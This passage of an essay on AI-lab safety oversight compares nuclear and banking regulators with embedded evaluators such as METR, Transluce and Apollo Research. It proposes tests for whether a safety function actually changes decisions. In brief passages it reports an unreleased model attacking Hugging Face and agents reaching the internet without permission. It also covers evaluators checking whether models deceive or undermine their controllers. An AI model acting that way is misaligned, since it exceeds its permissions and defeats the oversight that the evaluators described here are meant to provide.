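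The NRC enforced its demand badly, but the demand may well have prevented an accident. Several years of internal oversight had not uncovered the cavity. FENOC found it because it had promised the NRC to examine all 69 tubes, where it expected only cracks. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to thirteen months after 16 February. Refuelling shutdowns came about two years apart, so if the company had inspected the lid in 2002 only as carefully as it did in 2000, it could have restarted the reactor and run it until the lining burst. The estimate is very uncertain, and somebody might have noticed the hole anyway.

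### What changed afterwards

The NRC kept Davis-Besse shut for two years. A special panel gave FirstEnergy a list of things to fix, including its management programmes as well as the lid. The company replaced the plant's managers and spent about $640 million on the shutdown and repairs. At the time, the NRC could fine an operator up to $120,000 per violation per day, so two years of fines for a single violation would have come to less than $90 million. The shutdown cost the company much more, and the cost kept rising until the regulator was satisfied.

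The regulator was slower to change itself. GAO made five recommendations and the NRC rejected two. It said it already had enough guidance for deciding on shutdowns, which is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2001. It also refused to look for early signs of declining safety in how a company was run, arguing that this would amount to managing the plant. That argument has some merit, because a regulator who helps to run a company's safety department will find it awkward to criticise the results. But two years later the NRC added safety culture, meaning the habits and priorities that decide how people treat safety, to its inspections. INPO had published its own principles on the subject in 2004.

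Davis-Besse therefore supports a weaker version of the argument for outside force. The NRC had access to the plant and the power to close it, but it lacked a rule for when to use that power and an inspector who understood what he was seeing.

### Regulators inside Lehman

Lehman's regulators had plenty of access but hardly used their power. The SEC supervised the bank under a programme that investment banks joined voluntarily, in return for permission to calculate their capital with their own models. Lehman sent it risk figures every month. SEC staff could see that the bank was exceeding its own risk limits, but according to Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy examiner, they did not try to stop it. They regarded the limits as the bank's business.

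After Bear Stearns, another investment bank, almost collapsed in March 2008, the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put staff in Lehman's offices. The New York Fed might now have to lend to Lehman, and it wanted to know whether the bank could survive a run, in which all its lenders demanded their money back at once. The New York Fed designed two stress tests, and Lehman failed both. Lehman failed again when the New York Fed changed the assumptions, then passed a test it had designed itself. Valukas found no sign that either agency required Lehman to act on these results.

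Each agency had a reason to hold back. The New York Fed thought of the SEC as the supervisor. The SEC could have taken away Lehman's favourable treatment on capital, but doing so in the summer of 2008 might have started the run everyone feared. Such a threat is useful only early on, and nobody felt the need for it then. Eleven days after the bankruptcy, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said "voluntary regulation does not work". He thought the programme was flawed from the start because banks could choose whether to take part.

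A port inspector who has the power to stop a boat leaving, but sees only the papers that the operations director sends her, will seldom know when to use that power. An inspector who has access to the whole boat but can't stop it leaving can be more useful, because she can tell the passengers what she finds, provided that she is allowed to talk to them. Lehman's regulators kept what they knew to themselves, so investors and lenders never had the chance to act on it.

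### What INPO does without legal power

INPO is the best reply to Cox. It cannot fine or close a plant, yet most people who have studied it credit it with much of the improvement in American plants since the 1980s. Its teams include staff from other utilities, who can recognize a badly run control room. It grades each plant from 1 to 5 and reads out the results at an annual meeting of chief executives. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

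The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why the utilities put up with this. A serious accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them, so each had a stake in how the others behaved. But Rees also concluded that INPO depended on the backing of the regulator, the NRC. For example, INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC discovered that control room staff were sleeping on duty and issued its one shutdown order. INPO then told the company's board that the managers were to blame, and the two most senior executives soon left. INPO knew more about the plant than the NRC did, but the board began to listen after the NRC had closed it.

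As with nuclear utilities, one AI lab's actions can harm the others, as the reaction to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face showed. An INPO for AI would still be hard to build. When INPO began, most utilities had a local monopoly and lost nothing by showing their methods to engineers from another state. AI labs sell competing products, and a visiting team from Google could learn a lot at Anthropic that had nothing to do with safety. Labs also have no equivalent of the NRC overseeing them. Those that want outside checks have therefore turned to small research organisations that don't build frontier models.

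### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Outside evaluators who work inside a company in this way are called embedded assessors. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The assessors study that material and publish their conclusions instead.

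The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic gives six METR staff company laptops, desks and about the same access as its own risk assessment team. They don't see customer data or legal advice, and they see the design of the models only with special approval. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. Anthropic makes the final decision on what falls into those categories, though METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

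Anthropic compares this to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but the comparison is only partly right. Unlike METR, a bank examiner's agency can order a bank to stop an activity or raise more capital, but it normally keeps its findings secret, while METR can publish them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, mainly because Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. He adds that METR is too small for the job and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

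Funding is less of a worry. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Who pays also matters less than whether the payer can stop paying. The companies the NRC regulates supply about 87 percent of its budget, but they owe the fees by law and can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

The access has already changed what outsiders know. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review, though Anthropic removed nothing. They agreed with the company that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because the safeguards were good. According to 春夏冬, examples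 in the private version of the risk report convinced them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested.

A longer assessment followed on 5 November. METR had spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Because this work began before the October announcement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic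 said the material could speed up other developers. That may be true, but readers have to trust METR's conclusion, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

Publishing may nonetheless have had an effect. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, the threshold in its policy. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report called it plausible that the company had passed that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) made the disagreement public on 5 November by judging it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The company had its own figures and may have been about to say so anyway. But a board that reads an outsider's doubts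 in a published report can't later claim, as Lehman's directors did about the stress tests, that it never noticed them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman promised outsiders employee-like access to OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced a narrower arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each for a particular piece of work.

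Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks from early December to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception. They see a handful of models, selected tests and many records of past runs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. It pays for the computing but not for the work. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access.

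The ban on reporting about internal models is the most serious of these limits. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Under Transluce's terms, an assessor could find a similar problem before it did damage and be unable to tell the public.

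Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months on whether models try to undermine the people controlling them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo explaining that it can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that OpenAI refused.

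Employees who are not on an approved list can still approach Apollo's team, but the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A company would want this rule because a casual remark can be wrong or reveal a trade secret. But if the ferry company's deckhands had to tell the operations director before talking to the port inspector about the bow door, most of them would avoid the subject. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which the industry has no standards yet.

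Under the other two agreements, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within it, while Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may be very useful, but the company belongs in the first line with the others who help build the models.

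OpenAI's terms are better than Anthropic's in one important way. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board, and it can take a dispute over access directly to the committee. The committee, which can halt a release, therefore gets information that the executives can't edit.

| Outsider | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it sees | Limits on publishing | Power to stop work |
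|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC at a nuclear plant | The government | Mostly operators, through compulsory fees | The whole plant | Set by law | Can order a shutdown |
| INPO at a nuclear plant | The industry | Its members | The whole plant | Keeps its reports confidential | None |
| METR at Anthropic (October terms) | Anthropic | METR's own funds, at least in part | About what internal risk staff see | Redactions in agreed categories, no veto | None |
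| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves its staff | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | A few models, selected tests and records | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models | None, but can go to the board's committee |

Without waiting for a law, a lab could give assessors both METR's access at Anthropic and Transluce's route to the board. The board's committee would appoint them for a fixed term, so that management could not end the contract after a bad report. They could also have the same right as an internal reviewer to hold a decision until the committee has heard them. The company could still cancel all this, as Gyges says, but the directors would have to do it themselves, and the assessors could announce the cancellation.

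### Auditors and the power to block

The outside auditors due under the White House Accord will need a standard to check companies against. The Accord's minimum standards are due a month after the auditors, and they may not help much with the hardest judgments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims an auditor could verify. She would rather companies publish the evidence, so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

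This objection applies less to the internal function. An auditor can establish whether the safety group received the full test results, or whether an executive overruled it, without a theory of misalignment. But she needs some independence from the client. HBOS had KPMG investigate a complaint about controls that KPMG had audited. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and 春夏冬 reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a business to protect. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or the government, but neither arrangement exists yet.

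None of these auditors could stop a model. Congress has competing proposals for giving the government that power. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In November Dario Amodei outlined a law with mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to shut out smaller ones.

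Davis-Besse is a good test for the wording. In the autumn of 2001 the NRC did not know about the hole, and it estimated that the chance of an accident before the spring was fairly low. A government lawyer could not have shown a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, although the lid was already most of the way to failing. The NRC could insist on an inspection because the operator had to justify running without one. An AI law that puts the burden of proof on the government would repeat the mistake of the Challenger call, where engineers had to prove that the booster would fail. Putting the burden on the lab could keep a harmless model off the market for months, which is a real drawback, but the lab could end the delay by producing the evidence.

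Outside pressure can also produce safety structures without results. The Dodd-Frank Act forced banks to create risk committees, and researchers found no reduction in risk. By contrast, the owners of Davis-Besse and Millstone had to show the NRC results before they could restart, and the right organisation chart was not enough. A law that requires a lab to have a safety team is therefore likely to do less than one that keeps a model switched off until someone outside the lab accepts the team's evidence.

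### A weaker nuclear regulator

Outside checks can also weaken, and the NRC has been under pressure for the past two years. In February 2025 President Trump put the rules of independent agencies under White House review. In May he ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on each application for a new reactor within 18 months. In June he dismissed one of its five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. The rules the NRC proposed this July would make some independent reviews optional.

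Supporters of these changes argue that the old NRC was so slow that it kept safe reactors from being built, and some of the proposals do focus on plants that repeat a proven design. The agency still has its resident inspectors and can still close a plant. Nobody can yet show that reactors have become more dangerous, and because serious accidents are rare, it could take decades to gather the evidence.

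The commission's independence, by contrast, has fairly clearly weakened. Even in 2001, when commissioners expected to serve out their terms, the NRC gave way to a company over six weeks of lost production. A commissioner today who wants to shut a plant against the White House's wishes has to consider what happened to Hanson. Operators that kept their internal checks only because the NRC demanded them will now have less reason to keep them. An AI lab that expects a future regulator to do its checking should expect that regulator to face the same pressure, probably from a government that wants the lab to win a race.

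## Testing whether a safety function is effective or ceremonial

Anyone judging a lab's safety function, such as a new director, an embedded assessor or a government inspector, will usually first see an organisation chart, a published framework and some meeting minutes. HBOS would have done well on such evidence. Its chart showed all the required functions, and an outside review had endorsed its risk framework four years before the bank failed.

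### Why good paperwork proves little

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations create many departments and procedures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as proper. A company that has them can raise money more easily and is harder to accuse of negligence. Safety departments are among Meyer and Rowan's examples of units that organisations value "whether or not these units contribute measurably" to output.

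An organisation's formal structure often gets in the way of daily work, and organisations cope by letting the work depart from the structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Suppose a port expects every ferry to carry a signed door inspection form. If a careful inspection takes forty minutes and the ferry is in port for only thirty, crews will sign the form without inspecting the doors, and the company will have a complete set of forms but hardly any inspections.

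Decoupling can last because few people want to look closely. In Meyer and Rowan's account, managers set vague goals and avoid collecting results that could embarrass them, while boards and government agencies accept credentials at face value. This should happen most where results are hard to judge. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school taught somebody badly. A safety function's results are the accidents it prevents, and these are about as hard to judge as any department's results.

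Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples, many from schools and hospitals, but did not measure how common decoupling is. They also did not regard it as fraud. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that a gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or unplanned. A sincere, hard-working head of safety can therefore run a ceremonial function, so looking for effects on decisions is a better test than looking for bad faith.

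Audits don't reliably show whether a safety function is effective or ceremonial. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) describes how organisations reshape themselves so that auditors can check them. They build systems that leave a trail of documents, and their staff come to treat the documents as the facts about performance, even when they know how much the documents leave out. Power's earlier essay on the financial crisis, *The risk management of nothing*, concluded that this kind of risk management gives limited security at best and illusory security at worst. Records are still useful, and Power also argues that an audit trail can make a value such as safety visible and workable. A lab can't count its overruled objections, for example, unless it writes them down.

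In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out that a company can carry out a policy and still not achieve its purpose. For example, Lehman ran stress tests every month, but they left out the property investments that contributed to its collapse. The Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2024), a guide that British nuclear operators wrote for their own oversight teams, treats compliance as only the starting point for judging performance.

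### Seven signs and the records behind them

| Sign of an effective function | Record that would show it | Who holds it | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff delay or change decisions, at a cost | First proposal, final decision, old and new launch dates | Product and finance teams | Blame an ordinary delay on safety, or ask for too much and then "give way" |
| Managers give reasons when they overrule an objection | Signed votes, dissents and replies | Safety staff, with copies for the board's committee | Settle serious objections in conversation and record only trivial ones |
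| Nobody loosens a limit during a breach | Dated versions of the limit beside the test results | Whoever runs the tests, and the board secretary | Leave the limit alone and change how staff calculate the result |
| Reviewers get enough time | Time stamps on the final model, the reports and the approval | Engineering team | Start the clock on an early version, then release a later one |
| Safety staff have high rank and stay | Rank, pay, dates of arrival and departure, next job | Personnel department | Hand out grand titles, or keep only the people who never object |
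| Safety posts have people in them | Approved posts and people in post, month by month | Personnel and finance departments | Abolish the empty post, or name a stand-in who has another full-time job |
| The board hears bad news in time | Board papers beside the reports they summarise | Board secretary | Put the warning in a long appendix, or report an average |

The most important sign that a safety function is effective is that it changes decisions. To help judge whether the safety staff caused a change, an assessor can look at what the product team was planning a month earlier and ask what the company gave up. If a lab cites safety when it postpones a launch by a week, but its servers weren't ready anyway, the safety staff may have had nothing to do with the delay.

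If managers overrule every objection, the safety function is probably weak, but if they accept every objection, it may be objecting only to plans they have already dropped. One quick check is to choose five objections that managers accepted last year and see whether the promised fixes exist. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects nuclear operators' boards to track actions arising from independent challenge until they are complete, so a well-run board should already have the list.

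Staff turnover is also an ambiguous sign, since people leave for many reasons and a comfortable ceremonial department may keep its staff for years. HBOS had three risk directors in three years, which was a bad sign mainly because none had a background in risk. An assessor should ask what each person objected to in the months before leaving.

Most of the tricks in the table work on one record at a time. They are harder to carry out when the assessor compares records from people with different interests, such as the safety team's account of a delay and the engineers' list of unfixed bugs. Such comparisons require a lot of access. Gomez and colleagues divide what an auditor might see into structural information (such as organisation charts), procedural information (such as internal reports), operational information (such as interviews and incident records) and technical information (such as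 logs). An assessor who gets only structural information can't check most of the seven signs. The Safety Directors Forum recommends that an oversight team have written authority to go anywhere and look at anything, with any exceptions stated in advance.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an effective safety function changes 5 percent of the decisions it reviews and a ceremonial one changes 0.5 percent, because even a ceremonial function occasionally catches a glaring problem. These rates are invented. If a function changes each decision independently with probability p, the probability that it changes none of n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ.

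| Record | Probability if effective | Probability if ceremonial | Which it favours, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes in 4 decisions | 0.81 | 0.98 | Ceremonial, 1.2 times |
| No changes in 40 | 0.13 | 0.82 | Ceremonial, 6 times |
| No changes in 100 | 0.006 | 0.61 | Ceremonial, about 100 times |
| One change in 4 | 0.17 | 0.02 | Effective, 9 times |
| One change in 40 | 0.27 | 0.16 | Effective, 1.6 times |

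A director who initially thought the lab's safety function was equally likely to be effective or ceremonial should be only 55 percent confident that it is ceremonial after four decisions without a change. After 40 such decisions, the director should be about 86 percent confident. A lab with four major releases a year would need ten years to reach 40 decisions, and by then it would probably have reorganised its safety staff several times.

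A single changed decision is much more informative when there are few decisions. If safety staff got OpenAI to shelve the new version of Astra against the product team's wishes, that is good evidence that they have influence. But outsiders don't know who was behind the decision, and a company that wanted to look careful would need to stage only one such event.

The results depend heavily on the invented rates. If an effective function changes only 1 percent of decisions, 40 decisions without a change favour the ceremonial explanation by a factor of just 1.2. No AI lab has published the figures needed to estimate the real rates. Decisions are also rarely independent, so ten approvals that all rely on the same safety argument should count as little more than one.

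### Small decisions, drills and planted concerns

A lab with few major releases still makes hundreds of smaller decisions that affect safety, such as whether to give an agent new tools, let it run for longer, open a model to another team, exempt a project from monitoring or close an incident. If safety staff review 100 of these in a year and change none, a director has good reason to worry. Frequent changes are weaker evidence that the reviews are effective, because managers may let safety staff win small arguments and overrule them on large ones. A count of changed decisions should therefore group them by how much the lab gave up to make each change.

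Drills can provide evidence that ordinary work doesn't. OpenAI could set off a serious security alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning the people on call, and see whether they follow its 30-minute rule.

The board's committee could also plant a false concern, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails. An engineer who knows about the test reports a realistic but invented result through the normal channel, for example that an agent has copied a password it should not have. The committee then sees whether the warning arrives, how long it takes and which details are lost on the way. A test like this at NASA in 1985 might have shown that an 18-page analysis could reach headquarters as a single chart.

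Suppose a working channel delivers nine in ten warnings to the committee and a broken one delivers three in ten. The probability that three planted warnings all arrive is 0.73 with a working channel and 0.027 with a broken one, a ratio of 27. These figures are also invented, but if they were right, three tests in a year would provide more evidence about the channel than 40 releases without a change would provide about the function.

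Someone outside management should be able to end the test before anybody cancels a launch or alarms a customer over it. The committee should tell the participants afterwards that it was a test and avoid punishing individuals. It should keep such tests rare, since staff who suspect every alarm is a drill will respond more slowly to a real one.

Thiokol's engineers raised their warning in the decisive meeting and were still overruled. A planted concern shows whether a warning reaches executives, but not whether they would give up money because of it. To learn that, the committee has to study real cases in which safety and revenue conflicted.

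### Deterrence or silence

The ferry company's safety officer, who has not refused a sailing in five years, could say that the captains no longer propose dangerous ones. A lab's head of safety could likewise say that developers fix problems before they submit a model for review. This is plausible, and good safety functions may have much of their effect this way. It also weakens the calculation above, which misses any decision that changes before review. But an officer whom everybody ignores would have the same record and could offer the same defence.

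If she is deterring the captains, boats should stay in port on rough days when they were scheduled to sail, and captains should phone her about doubtful cases. At a lab, early drafts would be riskier than the proposals that reach the review, and developers could name the comment or conversation that made them change their plans. If developers don't take the review seriously, their drafts and final proposals will look much the same. An assessor can also ask the captains separately what she would refuse. Captains who have learned to respect her limits should give similar and fairly specific answers.

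If she is ill for two months and the captains start sailing in heavier seas, she was probably restraining them. If nothing changes, the result is less clear, because the captains may have kept the good habits she enforced.

A safety officer usually deters people through her reputation, so somebody should be able to recall the last time she won an expensive argument. But a reputation may not deter everyone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rarely used power to close plants did not stop the owner of Davis-Besse from holding out for a later inspection.

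The most direct test is for the board's committee to ask a developer to request something the lab's standard clearly forbids, such as a three-day run for an agent that staff have tested for only eight hours. If the safety staff approve it, deterrence is a poor explanation for their clean record. If they refuse, deterrence becomes more believable, although developers would also have to know beforehand that the staff would refuse.

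Later incidents can also show whether an absence of warnings reflects deterrence or silence. If the safety function deters bad behaviour, investigators should seldom find serious problems that people in the company knew about but the safety function did not. At OpenAI, an absence of warnings in early June 2026 would have reflected silence, because a team had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission.

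### What outsiders can check

Most of these records are never made public. An outsider can use public documents to compare successive versions of a framework, track who holds the senior safety posts and for how long, and find out who has the formal power to stop a release. Overruled objections and board papers normally stay hidden unless somebody leaks them or a court obtains them.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI companies in July. A panel of seven outside experts assigned the grades using 37 indicators. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. The other five got a D− or an F.

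Several of the panel's criticisms concern whether safety staff can change a decision. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The panel could not establish who at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. At xAI, it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. A threshold without any such procedure is almost purely ceremonial. Executives' power to override is weaker evidence that a safety function is ceremonial, because advisers without a veto can still be effective if executives nearly always follow their recommendations.

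Meta is the clearest publicly visible example of decoupling between policy and practice. Its whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the Future of Life Institute judged that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. The reviewers could find the gap because there was public evidence of both the policy and Meta's conduct.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) said this suggested that the labs' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Outsiders can observe this sign fairly well because the labs publish their frameworks, but they can seldom tell how close a model was to the old limit when the company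 changed it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the documents themselves in more detail, scoring twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and Anthropic's was the highest. The Future of Life Institute found the same weaknesses, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two assessments were fully separate. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues work, and used some of SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own panel did the grading.

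The index has other limitations, some of which it acknowledges. It can't verify what companies report and has to assume official statements are true, and it may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to document. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so a good grade there reveals little about whether reviewers have ever delayed a model. An indicator in another category rewards companies for answering the institute's own survey. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's summer reorganisation and the arrival of embedded assessors.

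A company can also improve its score by writing a better document, which is the problem Power described. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) reported a persistent gap between the companies' governance frameworks and their practice. Its examples included a lack of independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for action. Many of these faults are in the frameworks themselves, so they are better evidence that the frameworks were weak than that the companies ignored them.

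Labs could make it much easier for outsiders to judge whether a safety function is effective by publishing a few numbers each year: how many decisions the safety staff reviewed, how many they changed, how many objections managers overruled, how many days the median review took, and how many months each senior safety post was empty. None of these would help a competitor build a model. An embedded assessor with METR's level of access at Anthropic could check them against the original records, which would make them harder to inflate.
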